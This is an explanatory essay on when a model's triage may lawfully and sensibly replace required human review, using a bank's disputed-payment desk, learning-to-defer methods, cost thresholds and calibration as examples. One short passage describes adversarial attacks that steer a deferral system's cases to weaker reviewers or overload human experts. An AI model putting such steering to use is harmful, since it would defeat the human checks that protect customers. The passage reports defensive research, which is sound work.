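# When Automated Triage Can Replace Required Human Review

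## What does it mean for a model to replace a required human step?

A bank's dispute desk handles customers' reports that money has left their accounts by mistake or theft. A typical report concerns a debit-card payment that the customer never made. In the United States, most such reports fall under Regulation E, the federal rule for disputed electronic payments, and are called *notices of error*. The bank must investigate promptly and generally decide within 10 business days (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). It can usually take 45 days if it gives *provisional credit*, meaning that it returns the disputed money to the customer while it investigates.

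The desk has more of these reports than its staff can read with care. Visa (2026), the card network, processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, though that count isn't limited to payments covered by Regulation E. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), a survey of financial institutions, three quarters of respondents had seen attempted debit-card fraud and 56% had lost money to it. Banks therefore buy software to help with disputes. Visa sells predictive models to guide the analysts who decide them, and a tool that summarises merchants' documents for those analysts. *How AI Is Transforming Fraud and Dispute Management for Financial Institutions*, from the vendor Quavo, reports that its clients automatically resolve 20–25% of eligible disputes, most of them simple Regulation E claims. That is a sales figure, but it gives a rough idea of current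 practice.

*Automated triage* means using a model to decide whether, when or how thoroughly a person examines a case. Banks, tax authorities and benefit agencies all use it. It raises a legal problem when it affects a *mandatory human process*, which is a review, investigation or hearing that a law, rule or binding policy requires and that people usually carry out.

### The desk's vocabulary

Suppose a customer reports a $400 card payment that she did not make. The model uses the claim and the account's records to estimate a 0.97 probability that the claim is valid. Its answer is "valid", and its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to its own answer being right, is 0.97. If it had estimated a 0.03 probability that the claim was valid, its answer would be "invalid", also with a confidence of 0.97.

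The bank sets a confidence threshold, and *deferral* happens when the model's confidence falls below it and the model passes the claim to a person instead of deciding it. The *automated deferral policy* is the rule that determines which claims the model decides and which go to staff. The policy's *coverage* is the share of claims the model decides. For example, if the model decides 600 of the 1,000 claims that arrive in a day, coverage is 60%.

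An *adverse decision* denies, ends, freezes or reduces something a person claims or holds. An adverse decision on a valid claim is a *wrongful denial*, which leaves the customer to bear the loss of money a thief took. A favourable decision on an invalid claim is a *wrongful payment*, for which the bank or the merchant usually pays. A single accuracy figure does not distinguish between these errors. A model that is right 97% of the time could make nearly all its mistakes against honest customers or nearly all in favour of dishonest ones. Desks using these two models would deserve very different treatment, even before anyone estimates what each kind of error costs.

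### Four uses of triage

How much of the human step a model replaces depends on how the bank or agency uses its score. In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) rank nine uses of AI in unemployment claims by their probable influence on the outcome, from moving documents to deciding a claim with no person involved. They argue that safeguards should increase with the system's autonomy, and that a single legal category for every AI tool that touches a benefit would overregulate harmless ones. Most triage falls into four uses.

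The model can decide the case outright. After a customer reports fraud, software described in a Visa product sheet (2023) automatically grants provisional credit, then either opens a dispute or writes off the amount, depending on the bank's settings. If it writes off the amount, the customer keeps the money and no analyst has to review the claim. Automated systems can also decide against the claimant. Martin and colleagues recount that Michigan's system falsely accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud, and that some reported fines as high as $100,000. Bank of America also used a filter to deny claims.

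A model can also shorten the human check. The Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), a regulation on disability benefit claims, sets up a fast route for claims with a "high degree of probability" that the person is disabled. An examiner still decides on the evidence in the file, but the state agency can certify the result without the signature of a medical or psychological consultant. To qualify for this route, a claim must also meet a condition unrelated to the model's confidence, which is that the agency expects to verify the claimant's statements easily and quickly.

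A model that reorders the queue changes when the human check happens but does not remove it. The same disability programme uses such a model at its first stage. According to the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, the model identifies claims that are likely to be approved and have medical evidence readily available, so staff can approve some cases in days instead of months. Models can also delay claims. The Social Security Administration's 2024 inventory of AI systems lists one that identifies high-risk online claims, which then go for further review before staff take any other step towards a decision. Delays can themselves cause harm. Martin and colleagues report that when applications for unemployment benefits surged in the pandemic, the share that states paid on time fell from 97% to below 60%.

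Lastly, a model can choose which cases get extra scrutiny. This adds human work, but if staffing is fixed, the other cases get less attention. The Social Security Administration's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2026) describes a model that selects approvals for a second look from among those most likely to be wrong, and a similar model for denials.

The table crosses the four uses with the direction of the decision that the model makes, predicts or sends for checking.

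| Use of triage | Favourable to the person | Adverse to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding the case outright | Software credits a bank customer and writes off the loss (Visa) | Michigan's system accuses a claimant of fraud (Martin and colleagues) |
| Shortening the human check | An examiner approves a disability claim without a consultant's signature (Social Security Administration) | An official reviews a model's preliminary finding that an unemployment claim fails (a possible use in Martin and colleagues) |
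| Changing the order of the queue | Likely disability approvals go to the front (Social Security Administration) | High-risk online claims wait for further review (Social Security Administration) |
| Choosing cases for extra scrutiny | Staff recheck approvals that look wrong (Social Security Administration) | Staff recheck denials that look wrong (Social Security Administration) |

Martin and colleagues' spectrum has only one axis, influence on the outcome, and for triage that seems to leave out half the picture. The rules themselves often turn on direction. An examiner on the fast disability route who cannot reach a fully favourable result has to send the claim back to the ordinary procedure, so the shortcut can produce an approval and never a denial. In 2010 the Social Security Administration went further and let examiners approve such claims alone, with no medical consultant on the team,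 again only where the decision was fully favourable. (That permission came with an end date: December 28, 2018, in the text that the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces.)

Less review isn't always bad for the person under review. People already on disability benefits face periodic checks of whether they still qualify, and the Social Security Administration (2012) told Congress that it uses statistical scores to decide who gets a full medical review. The scores are based mainly on age, time on benefits, type of impairment and the number of earlier full reviews. Payments continue unless a review ends them, so a beneficiary who doesn't get a full review loses nothing. A customer at the dispute desk, by contrast, has already lost the money and needs a person or an automated system to act to get it back.

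### Where the human requirement comes from

The constitution, a statute, a regulation, a contract or an institution's own policy can require human involvement. These sources differ in who can change them and in what they require, which may be a decision by a person, a reasonable investigation, a hearing, or only the chance to appeal afterwards.

The constitutional requirement is *procedural due process*, the duty of American government to give notice and a fair chance to be heard when it takes life, liberty or property. It binds governments, so it ordinarily doesn't apply to a private bank's dispute desk. It also doesn't always require a hearing before the decision. Martin and colleagues cite *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, for the principle that the amount of process must fit the risk. In Social Security disability claims, much of the process comes after the initial decision.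 The Congressional Research Service's *Examining Changes to Social Security's Disability Appeals Process* describes how a state agency weighs the evidence and issues a decision, and how a claimant who loses gets a notice with the reasons and the right to appeal.

Statutes can be much more exact about who must approve a decision. Federal tax law, in the U.S. Code's *Procedural requirements* (2014), bars a tax penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the official who first determined it, or a designated higher official, has "personally approved (in writing)" that determination, which a model cannot do. But the same provision exempts certain routine penalties and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". According to the *2025 Purple Book* (2024) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office represents taxpayers within the IRS, this exemption generally covers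 a penalty that a computer proposes without human involvement. The same penalty can therefore need a supervisor's approval if an official proposes it but not if a computer does. The Advocate accepts this for mechanical penalties, such as those for filing late, but objects to it for negligence penalties, because someone has to judge whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply. The approval requirement remains in force, and the IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), which took effect on December 23, 2024, are meant to resolve uncertainty that recent court decisions had created about it.

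Contracts and internal policies can promise more than the law requires. An account agreement might offer every customer who loses a dispute a second review by a senior investigator, and the bank would then owe the customer that review even though no regulator required it. Internal policy is usually easier to withdraw than a contractual or legal requirement. The Social Security Administration uses similar models for two quality reviews. A statute requires the agency to review at least half of the disability approvals that states issue on adult claims, but its review of denials is discretionary, so the agency could end it without going to Congress.

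### Investigating without an investigator

Regulation E's central requirement is an investigation, but whether a person must conduct it is less clear than it seems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Procedures for resolving errors*, which contains the rule's text and official commentary, places the duty to investigate and to determine whether an error occurred on the "financial institution". Unlike the tax provision, it does not mention an employee, a supervisor or a signature. For cases where the bank has no agreement with the other party to the transfer, the commentary lists possible things to review, including the transaction records, the account's recent history, and how far the payment took place from the customer's home and usual locations. Software can retrieve and compare all of these.

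A confidence score alone still doesn't satisfy the duty. A bank in that position must look beyond the payment instructions if other information in its own records on the account could help resolve the claim. If it finds no error, it must give the customer a written explanation and, on request, the documents it relied on. Benton adds that when the customer says a transfer was unauthorised, the bank has to prove that it was authorised. A model that returned "invalid, 0.97" after reading one line of payment data would fail these requirements, as would a clerk who rejected the claim after reading the same line. Compliance depends on the quality of the inquiry, which leaves room for automation, but some claims will depend on evidence that a bank can hardly weigh without a person, such as two people's conflicting accounts of a phone call.

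This requirement does not apply when a bank decides in the customer's favour. Under the commentary, the bank may correct the account as the customer asks "without investigation", provided it meets the rule's other requirements.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about replacing a human step often mix up three questions: whether the model is accurate enough, whether the law allows anyone to omit the step, and whether anyone would discover the errors.

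A model's accuracy does not determine whether a bank may lawfully use it in place of an investigation. Even if a model is right 999 times in 1,000 when it labels a claim false, the bank cannot deny a claim on that label alone, because Regulation E forbids denial without a reasonable investigation. However, the provision on corrections would allow a bank to choose which claims to pay without investigation by tossing a coin, even though that method would be useless.

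Whether an error is discovered depends heavily on who has a reason to complain. A customer whom the desk wrongly pays will probably keep quiet. A customer whom it wrongly denies may protest, but the protest may lead nowhere, because a bank that has fully complied with the procedure generally has no further duty under it if the customer reports the same error again. Wrong approvals of disability benefits are also easy to miss, since a claimant who wins has no reason to appeal, but a compulsory review of approvals catches some of them. In fiscal year 2024, according to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations*, staff reviewed 354,496 approvals, returned 14,616 to the states for correction and expected about 5,700 to become denials, or 1.6% of those reviewed. Most of those mistakes would presumably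 have gone unnoticed without the review. The 1.6% isn't the error rate for all approvals, because a model had directed reviewers to the doubtful ones.

Banks could look for mistakes in their own decisions. Benton suggests that a bank's compliance staff sample past denials and check whether each investigation considered all the relevant records and met the burden of proof. Martin and colleagues recommend having people examine a random sample of a system's outputs. Benton's test can reveal only wrongful denials, because it excludes claims the bank paid. A random sample of all the model's decisions could also reveal wrongful payments.

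## When is a model's decision better than sending the case to a person?

Suppose for now that the law lets the dispute desk choose between the model and a person on every claim, and that the model's probabilities are accurate, though in practice they often aren't. The desk should then pick whichever option has the lower expected cost. The cost of using the model comes from its mistakes, while the cost of using a person comes from staff time and the person's mistakes.

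### Chow's rule

The oldest version of the problem has no reviewer in it, only a system that may decline to answer. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow set out the best rule for such a system. Count a wrong answer as a cost of 1, a right answer as 0 and a refusal as some amount c. If the system's confidence is q, its chance of being wrong is 1 − q, so answering has an expected cost of 1 − q. Answering is cheaper than refusing when 1 − q is below c, which gives the rule:

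answer if q > 1 − c

If an error is 20 times as bad as a refusal, the system should answer when it is more than 95% confident. The threshold depends only on this ratio, so 95% is not a safe level in itself. If errors became ten times as bad and refusals stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 99.5%.

Chow also showed that an operator can work out the error rate from the refusals alone. Suppose the operator lowers the confidence threshold from 95% to 94%. Each newly answered case has a 5–6% chance of being wrong, so the operator can calculate the expected number of extra errors from the number of extra answers, without checking any of them. This fails if the probabilities are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals, and proposes a separate threshold for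 each possible answer.

### An error limit instead of a price

Managers may find it easier to set a maximum error rate than to put a price on a refusal. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies systems of this kind, which pair a classifier with a second function that selects the cases the classifier answers. The paper measures both coverage and *selective risk*, the average loss on the cases answered. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the error rate on those cases. If the desk's model answers 600 of a day's 1,000 claims and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 2%.

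A stricter threshold usually lowers both coverage and the error rate on the cases the model decides. Plotting one against the other gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which a manager can use to find the highest coverage that keeps the error rate within, say, 2%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls maximizing coverage under an error limit the bounded-improvement model, to distinguish it from Chow's cost-based model.

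Requiring zero errors can force a system to refuse every case. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied noise-free problems, in which at least one of the rules available to the system always gives the right answer. If the set of rules is finite, the system can avoid all errors by answering only when every rule that fits its training examples agrees. With enough examples, it answers almost every case. But for some infinite sets of rules, including all the ways of separating cases with a straight line, a system facing certain mixes of cases can guarantee zero errors only by refusing them all. Disputed payments are harder still, since an honest claim and a false one can leave identical records.

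An average can also hide weak decisions. Suppose the model is 99.5% confident on 500 of its 600 claims and 90.5% confident on the other 100. It will make about 2.5 errors in the large group and 9.5 in the small one. The total of 12 meets the desk's 2% limit, but nearly one in ten decisions in the small group is wrong. Chow's rule applies to each claim separately, so the model's accuracy on the 500 easy claims doesn't affect whether the other 100 should go to a person.

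### Comparing the model with the reviewer

Chow's c is the same for every case, which assumes that the person who receives the refused cases is equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected to this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* with a medical example. A model performs badly on melanomas that lack pigment, so it passes them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their alternative, *learning to defer*, trains the model on the errors of the whole system, including the person's. They proved that this method reduces to the older approach when the person's loss is the same on every case.

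Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule. For a case x with right answer y, let h(x) be the model's answer and m the person's. Let r(x) be 0 if the model decides and 1 if the person does, and let c(x) be the cost of asking the person, measured in errors. The *joint loss* is then:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · (1{m ≠ y} + c(x)) ]

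The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over all cases. If the model decides a case, only the model's errors count. If the person decides, the loss is the person's errors plus the cost of asking. Choosing the smaller expected loss for each case gives the optimal rule:

defer if P(model is right | x) ≤ P(person is right | x) − c(x)

Suppose the model is 85% confident about a claim, reviewers get 92% of similar claims right, and each review counts as 0.05 of an error. Subtracting that from the reviewers' accuracy leaves 87%, which is higher than the model's 85%, so the claim should go to a person. If reviewers got only 88% of similar claims right, the result would be 83%, and the model should decide, even though its confidence is still 85%.

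The same reasoning applies when reviewers treat groups of people differently. Madras and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for gaps in error rates between groups, then ran experiments on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, strongly biased or inconsistent. Learning to defer improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system in all three settings. If a desk's reviewers wrongly denied more claims from one group of customers, this approach would send those reviewers fewer of that group's claims.

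### Why training needs a substitute loss

The joint loss describes what the desk wants, but it is hard to train a model on. Training makes small adjustments in the direction that reduces the loss, and a count of errors gives no direction. A small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the count stays the same until a claim crosses the threshold, when it jumps. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, notes that minimising such a count directly is intractable for many kinds of model. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function whose minimum lies in the same place or near it.

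Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss treats "defer" as one more possible answer, so the desk's model would have three outputs: "valid", "invalid" and "defer". On each training claim, the loss falls as the model puts more weight on the right answer. If the human reviewer got that claim right, the loss also falls as the model puts more weight on "defer". When the loss is at its minimum, the weight on each answer is proportional to the probability that the answer is right, and the weight on "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the probability that the reviewer is right. Choosing the output with the largest weight then gives the optimal rule when asking the reviewer is free, and a more general version of the surrogate handles other costs.

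A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it over all possible functions leads to the same decisions as the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent, and said that the loss used by Madras and colleagues is not. The guarantee is limited in practice because real models can't represent every function and real desks have limited data. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026), a summary of doctoral research, lists as an open problem that even consistent surrogates can produce suboptimal policies.

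Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which training the two parts together works better than estimating the model's accuracy and the reviewer's separately and comparing them, although they accept that the simpler, separate method is also consistent. The example has two groups of cases, a person who is perfect on the larger group, and a model that can only separate cases with a straight line. A model trained alone compromises between the groups and probably fits neither, while joint training lets it leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well. The argument depends on the model being too simple for the task, so it has less force for a desk with a powerful model and plenty of data.

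### The desk's two thresholds

Some errors in disputes do more harm than others, but so far we have counted them all the same. The following averages are invented but plausible. A wrongful payment costs $300. A wrongful denial costs $2,000, because the customer loses the money and may also miss rent, pay overdraft fees and spend weeks trying to get the money back. If reviewers wrongly deny 7 claims in 1,000 and wrongly pay 20 in 1,000, their mistakes cost an expected $20 per claim. Each review also costs $40 in staff time, so sending a claim to a person costs $60.

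Let p be the probability that the claim is valid. The expected costs are:

- Pay automatically: $300 × (1 − p)
- Deny automatically: $2,000 × p
- Send to a person: $60

Automatic payment is better than review when 300 × (1 − p) is less than 60, which requires more than 80% confidence that the claim is valid (p > 0.80). Automatic denial is better than review when 2,000 × p is less than 60, which requires more than 97% confidence that the claim is invalid (p < 0.03). Claims between these thresholds go to a person.

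Paying the $400 claim that the model rated 97% likely to be valid has an expected cost of $9, well below the $60 cost of a review. Denying a claim that the model rated 97% likely to be *invalid* has an expected cost of $60, the same as a review, so that claim is exactly at the threshold for denial. The thresholds for payment and denial both follow Chow's rule, with c equal to 60/300 for payments and 60/2,000 for denials. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) also calculates its break-even thresholds from a cost of review and a human error rate.

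The thresholds should also vary from claim to claim. If wrongly paying a small claim would cost only $25, a $60 review costs more than simply paying, however doubtful the claim. This is a plausible reason for a bank to write off small disputes. The thresholds should depend on reviewers' skill too. On a type of claim where reviewers' mistakes cost an expected $200, a referral costs $240, and the desk should pay automatically at 20% and deny automatically below 12%. Poor reviewing therefore makes automation look better even when the model has not improved.

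### When staff are scarce

The $60 figure assumes that the desk can always buy more reviewer time at the usual price. In a backlog, reviewing one claim means leaving another unreviewed, and the benefit lost on the other claim is part of the cost. Raising the cost of a referral moves both thresholds:

| Full cost of sending a claim to a person | Pay automatically if confidence in "valid" is above | Deny automatically if confidence in "invalid" is above |
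|---|---|---|
| $60 | 80% | 97% |
| $120 | 60% | 94% |
| $200 | 33% | 90% |
| $261 | 13% | 87% |

The two thresholds meet in the last row. A claim that is 13% likely to be valid has an expected cost of about $261 whether the desk pays or denies it, so no claim goes to a person when a review costs that much.

The right-hand column is troubling because the desk denies more people without review when it is short of staff. Regulation E bans denial without a reasonable investigation, even when there is a backlog. If the desk stops denying claims on the score alone, it can adjust only the payment threshold. Once a referral costs $300, the desk pays every claim, and the bank bears the cost of the shortage.

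Scarcity also affects which claims a person should see first. The benefit of a review is the cost of the cheapest automatic decision minus the $60 cost of the review. For a claim that is 50% likely to be valid, the cheapest automatic decision is to pay, at $150, so a review saves $90. For a claim that is 13% likely to be valid, a review saves about $201. Reviewers would therefore do the most good by starting with the 13% claims, but a desk that sends its least confident cases to people would start with the 50% claims.

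The desk must also decide which reviewer gets which claim. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), a critique by researchers linked to the fraud-detection company Feedzai, argues that learning to defer looks for the best decision-maker for each case but ignores that person's existing workload. Suppose a senior reviewer gets 95% of easy claims and 90% of hard ones right, a junior gets 94% and 70%, and each has time for one claim. If an easy claim arrives first and goes to the senior, the hard claim that follows must go to the junior, and the pair will get 1.65 claims right on average. Swapping the claims raises that to 1.84.

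Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), including several of the same researchers, addressed the complaint in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their method gives more serious mistakes more weight in training and assigns a whole batch of cases at once, within each reviewer's capacity. A team with hours or days to decide can use such batches more easily than one that must answer immediately.

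### Whose losses count

Most of the $2,000 cost of a wrongful denial falls on the customer. Suppose the bank bears only $200 of it, through complaints, lost business and occasional penalties. Denial would then be cheaper for the bank than a $60 review whenever 200 × p is less than 60, so it would deny claims automatically at 70% confidence instead of 97%. If it also ignored the harm from its reviewers' mistakes and counted only the $40 of staff time, the threshold would be 80%, still far too low. At the 70% threshold, if 100 claims were each 29% likely to be valid, the bank would wrongly deny about 29 customers to avoid a $60 review of each claim, and the expected harm would be $580 a claim.

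The bias can also be toward paying claims. If a merchant bears the loss when the bank pays a false claim, the bank has little reason to check before paying.

Published experiments can also build in one side's view of how serious each error is. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a thesis on screening bank-account applications, Pearson (2024) needed to know how bad it is to reject a legitimate applicant compared with accepting a fraudulent one, which the benchmark doesn't specify. Pearson started from an industry-style target, a 5% rate of false alarms on legitimate applications, and derived a ratio of 0.056 from the model's threshold. At this ratio, about 18 wrongly rejected applicants count as much as one missed fraud. The ratio may be reasonable for opening accounts, since a rejected applicant can often go to another bank, but it is based on what the industry tolerates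 and doesn't measure what applicants lose.

### Learning from reviewers who see few cases

To compare the model with the reviewer, the desk has to know how good the reviewer is on each kind of claim. Standard learning-to-defer methods estimate this from the reviewer's answer on every training case. Leitão and colleagues point out that a fraud team might review only the hardest 5% of transactions. Guessing how the team would have done on the other 95% is risky because the two groups differ so much. For the same reason, the system can't easily update itself from daily operation. The correct answers may also be missing, since some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right.

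Leitão and colleagues also worry about staff absences. Joint training can leave the model poor at the cases it will probably pass on, and if the reviewers fall ill, the model has to decide those cases itself. Madras and colleagues had mentioned a variant of training that keeps the model a good predictor on its own, but Leitão and colleagues note that the Madras paper showed no results for it.

Later work addresses some of these problems. Pearson trained a separate estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, which needs only one reviewer's opinion per case, and tested it with each reviewer labelling as few as one in forty of the training cases. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) drops the trained deferral model. It uses *conformal prediction*, a method that learns from past cases with known answers to produce, for each new case, a set of plausible answers that contains the right one at a chosen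 rate, such as 90%. If the set holds a single answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it picks a suitable expert based on each expert's past pattern of mistakes. Staff changes should be less disruptive because there is no deferral model to retrain. The method still needs a record of each reviewer's decisions, along with the right answers, on cases like those to come. A desk that sends its reviewers only the unusual cases won't have that record.

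Evidence about real reviewers is also limited. *A benchmarking framework and dataset for learning to defer in human-AI decision-making* reports that collecting expert decisions costs so much that researchers often test their methods on simplistic simulated experts.

### When the claims change

A deferral policy that worked last year may fail when thieves find a new method. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in the journal paper that followed the thesis, argue that a system should switch policies according to how uncertain it is. In one method from the thesis, the system sends a case straight to a person if it doesn't resemble the training data, and otherwise compares the model with the reviewers as usual. A second method keeps a single policy but reduces the model's confidence on unfamiliar cases.

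Pearson tested both on a synthetic dataset of a million bank-account applications, modelled on real ones. An alert model flagged about 29,000 of them, of which 12% were fraudulent, and each policy divided the flagged cases between a model and up to five simulated experts. To imitate changing conditions, Pearson added random noise to a fifth of the test cases. In the main comparison, 40% of cases went to the experts. Under heavy noise, switching had a loss of 4.83 per 100 cases, counting a missed fraud as 1. The loss was 5.48 for reducing the model's confidence, 5.89 for ordinary learning to defer, and 6.08 for random assignment. When the noise affected only the numerical features, switching and ordinary learning to defer had nearly equal losses of 5.06 and 5.07.

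Across a wider set of 500 scenarios, when noise was milder and at least 40% of cases went to people, ordinary learning to defer did better about 94% of the time than a simple policy of referring unfamiliar cases. Under heavier noise, the simple policy did better about 78% of the time. So comparing the model with the reviewer seems worthwhile only while the desk's estimates of both still hold. But random noise is a crude substitute for a new fraud scheme, and we can't infer from simulated experts that real analysts would cope with one.

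Even on familiar claims, it can be uncertain whether the model or a person would decide better. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) applies conformal prediction to this choice, so the result can be "model", "person" or "either". An earlier workshop version tested two ways of using this extra information, abstaining and looking for a consensus, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. It reports improvements over the usual method, and the 2026 paper reports safer decisions on tasks that include hate-speech classification. At a dispute desk, looking for a consensus might mean having both the model and a reviewer judge the claim, and calling in a senior investigator if they disagree.

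An attacker may also manipulate the deferral policy. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil et al., 2025) presents attacks that alter a system's inputs, and these sharply reduced the performance of existing deferral systems. Montreuil warns that an attacker could steer cases to a weaker decision-maker or overload the human experts. The paper also presents a defended system that kept its performance under the same attacks, and proves that it recovers the optimal policy despite such alterations. It is uncertain how well this defense would work for disputes, because a thief can invent a whole new story instead of slightly altering an old one.

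### What the arithmetic assumes

To set its thresholds, the desk has to put a dollar figure on every harm, and no single figure suits all customers. If a wrongful denial would cost a customer $6,000 because she would lose her flat, automatic denial of her claim requires 99% confidence. For a customer with savings, who would lose $500, 88% is enough. The desk rarely knows which kind of customer it is dealing with. The calculation also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. At $60 a review, skipping 34 reviews saves $2,040, slightly more than one wrongful denial costs. That exchange counts as a gain under the rule, even though the bank keeps the savings and an honest customer bears the loss.

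The other assumption is that a review is valuable only for its accuracy, since the joint loss includes only the reviewer's probability of being right and the cost of the review. A customer may also value an explanation, or the chance to put her case to someone who can change the result. The desk could try to put a price on this. If each review were worth $30 to the customer whatever the outcome, its net cost would fall to $30, and the thresholds would rise to 90% for payment and 98.5% for denial. But this works only for a benefit that the customer would happily exchange for money, which excludes a hearing that the law guarantees even to someone who is almost certain to lose.

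*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an alternative to deferral in which a person makes every decision and the system chooses only what information to show them. A bank could use this design where the law requires a human decision, though it would still have to pay someone to decide every claim.

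## How far can a model's confidence be trusted?

The desk's thresholds, 80% for paying and 97% for denying, work only if the model's percentages are accurate. Suppose that of the claims the model labels invalid with 97% confidence, only 92% are invalid. Out of 1,000 such claims, the desk would wrongly deny 80 customers instead of 30. At $2,000 each, that costs $160,000, while sending all 1,000 claims to a person would have cost $60,000. The bank could detect the problem only by comparing the scores with the right answers.

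### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence:

P(answer is right | confidence = q) = q, for every q

To test this, an analyst takes past claims with known answers and sorts them into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. A *reliability diagram* plots the share of right answers in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin b weighted by its share of the cases:

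ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |share right in b − average confidence in b|

A low ECE can hide an expensive mistake. If the 1,000 overconfident denials make up a tenth of the desk's claims and have a bin to themselves, and the model is perfectly calibrated on the rest, its ECE is 0.1 × 0.05, or half a percentage point, which most analysts would consider very good. The bank should therefore measure calibration on the claims it lets the model decide, which *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) calls selective calibration, and preferably on the denials alone.

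The choice of bins also affects ECE, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of language models' confidence. They prefer the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score needs no bins, but it mixes calibration with accuracy, so a good score doesn't prove good calibration.

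### Calibrated but useless

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 claims, 900 are valid. Model A rates every claim 90% likely to be valid. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it can't help the desk find the 100 false claims. Since 90% is above the payment threshold, the desk pays all 1,000 and loses $30,000. Model B rates 800 claims 100% likely to be valid and the other 200 50% likely, and it is also calibrated. The desk pays the 800 and sends the 200 to staff, at a total cost of $12,000.

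Model B is better because it can rank cases. The usual measure of ranking is *AUROC*, which *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) defines as the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one. Model A scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss, while model B scores 0.94. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an even odder case, in which a model has no calibration error because it is always wrong and always gives its answers 0% confidence.

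A model's confidence can also be far too high and still be a reasonable guide to which problems to try first. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's predictions of its own success on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its actual results. The average prediction was 62%, but the model solved only nine, or about 10%. Its predictions still had an AUROC of 0.71. It solved two of the 42 problems it had rated at 50–59%, and three of the eight it had rated at 80–89%.

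A model's bad percentages are easier to fix than its bad rankings. Guo and colleagues (2017) showed that modern neural networks were typically overconfident, and proposed *temperature scaling*, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number chosen using past cases. When there are only two possible answers, this leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that this rescaling does little to help a system choose which cases to answer, because it rarely changes the ranking. At the desk, relabelling "97%" as "92%" would send those claims to staff and prevent the $160,000 mistake, but it would not identify the 80 honest customers among the 1,000.

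### Three ways to get confidence from a language model

A conventional fraud model outputs a probability. A desk that wants software to read customers' letters and merchants' documents will probably use a language model, and must then decide what to count as confidence. The desk can ask the model to state a percentage, read the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer (its *token probability*), or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

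Some models' stated confidence is much more reliable than others'. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Guessing at random with 25% confidence earns a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. The researchers stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but that finding rests on the two leading models' near-identical scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is stronger evidence that newer models aren't always better calibrated, because it was among Google's most recent models and had by far the worst score, 0.367.

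A test closer to a bank's work also found large differences. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six companies' flagship models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When the models received only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated every answer at 90–100% confidence, averaging 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in that range, with 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy, but only 65% of the 20 answers it rated at 80–89% were right. The exact gaps are uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong.

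Grading errors can badly distort calibration results. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the answer keys for part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the revised questions, Gemini 3 Pro's measured calibration error fell from 74 to 45 with no change to the model. A bank that grades its model against reviewers' past decisions has the same problem whenever the reviewers were wrong.

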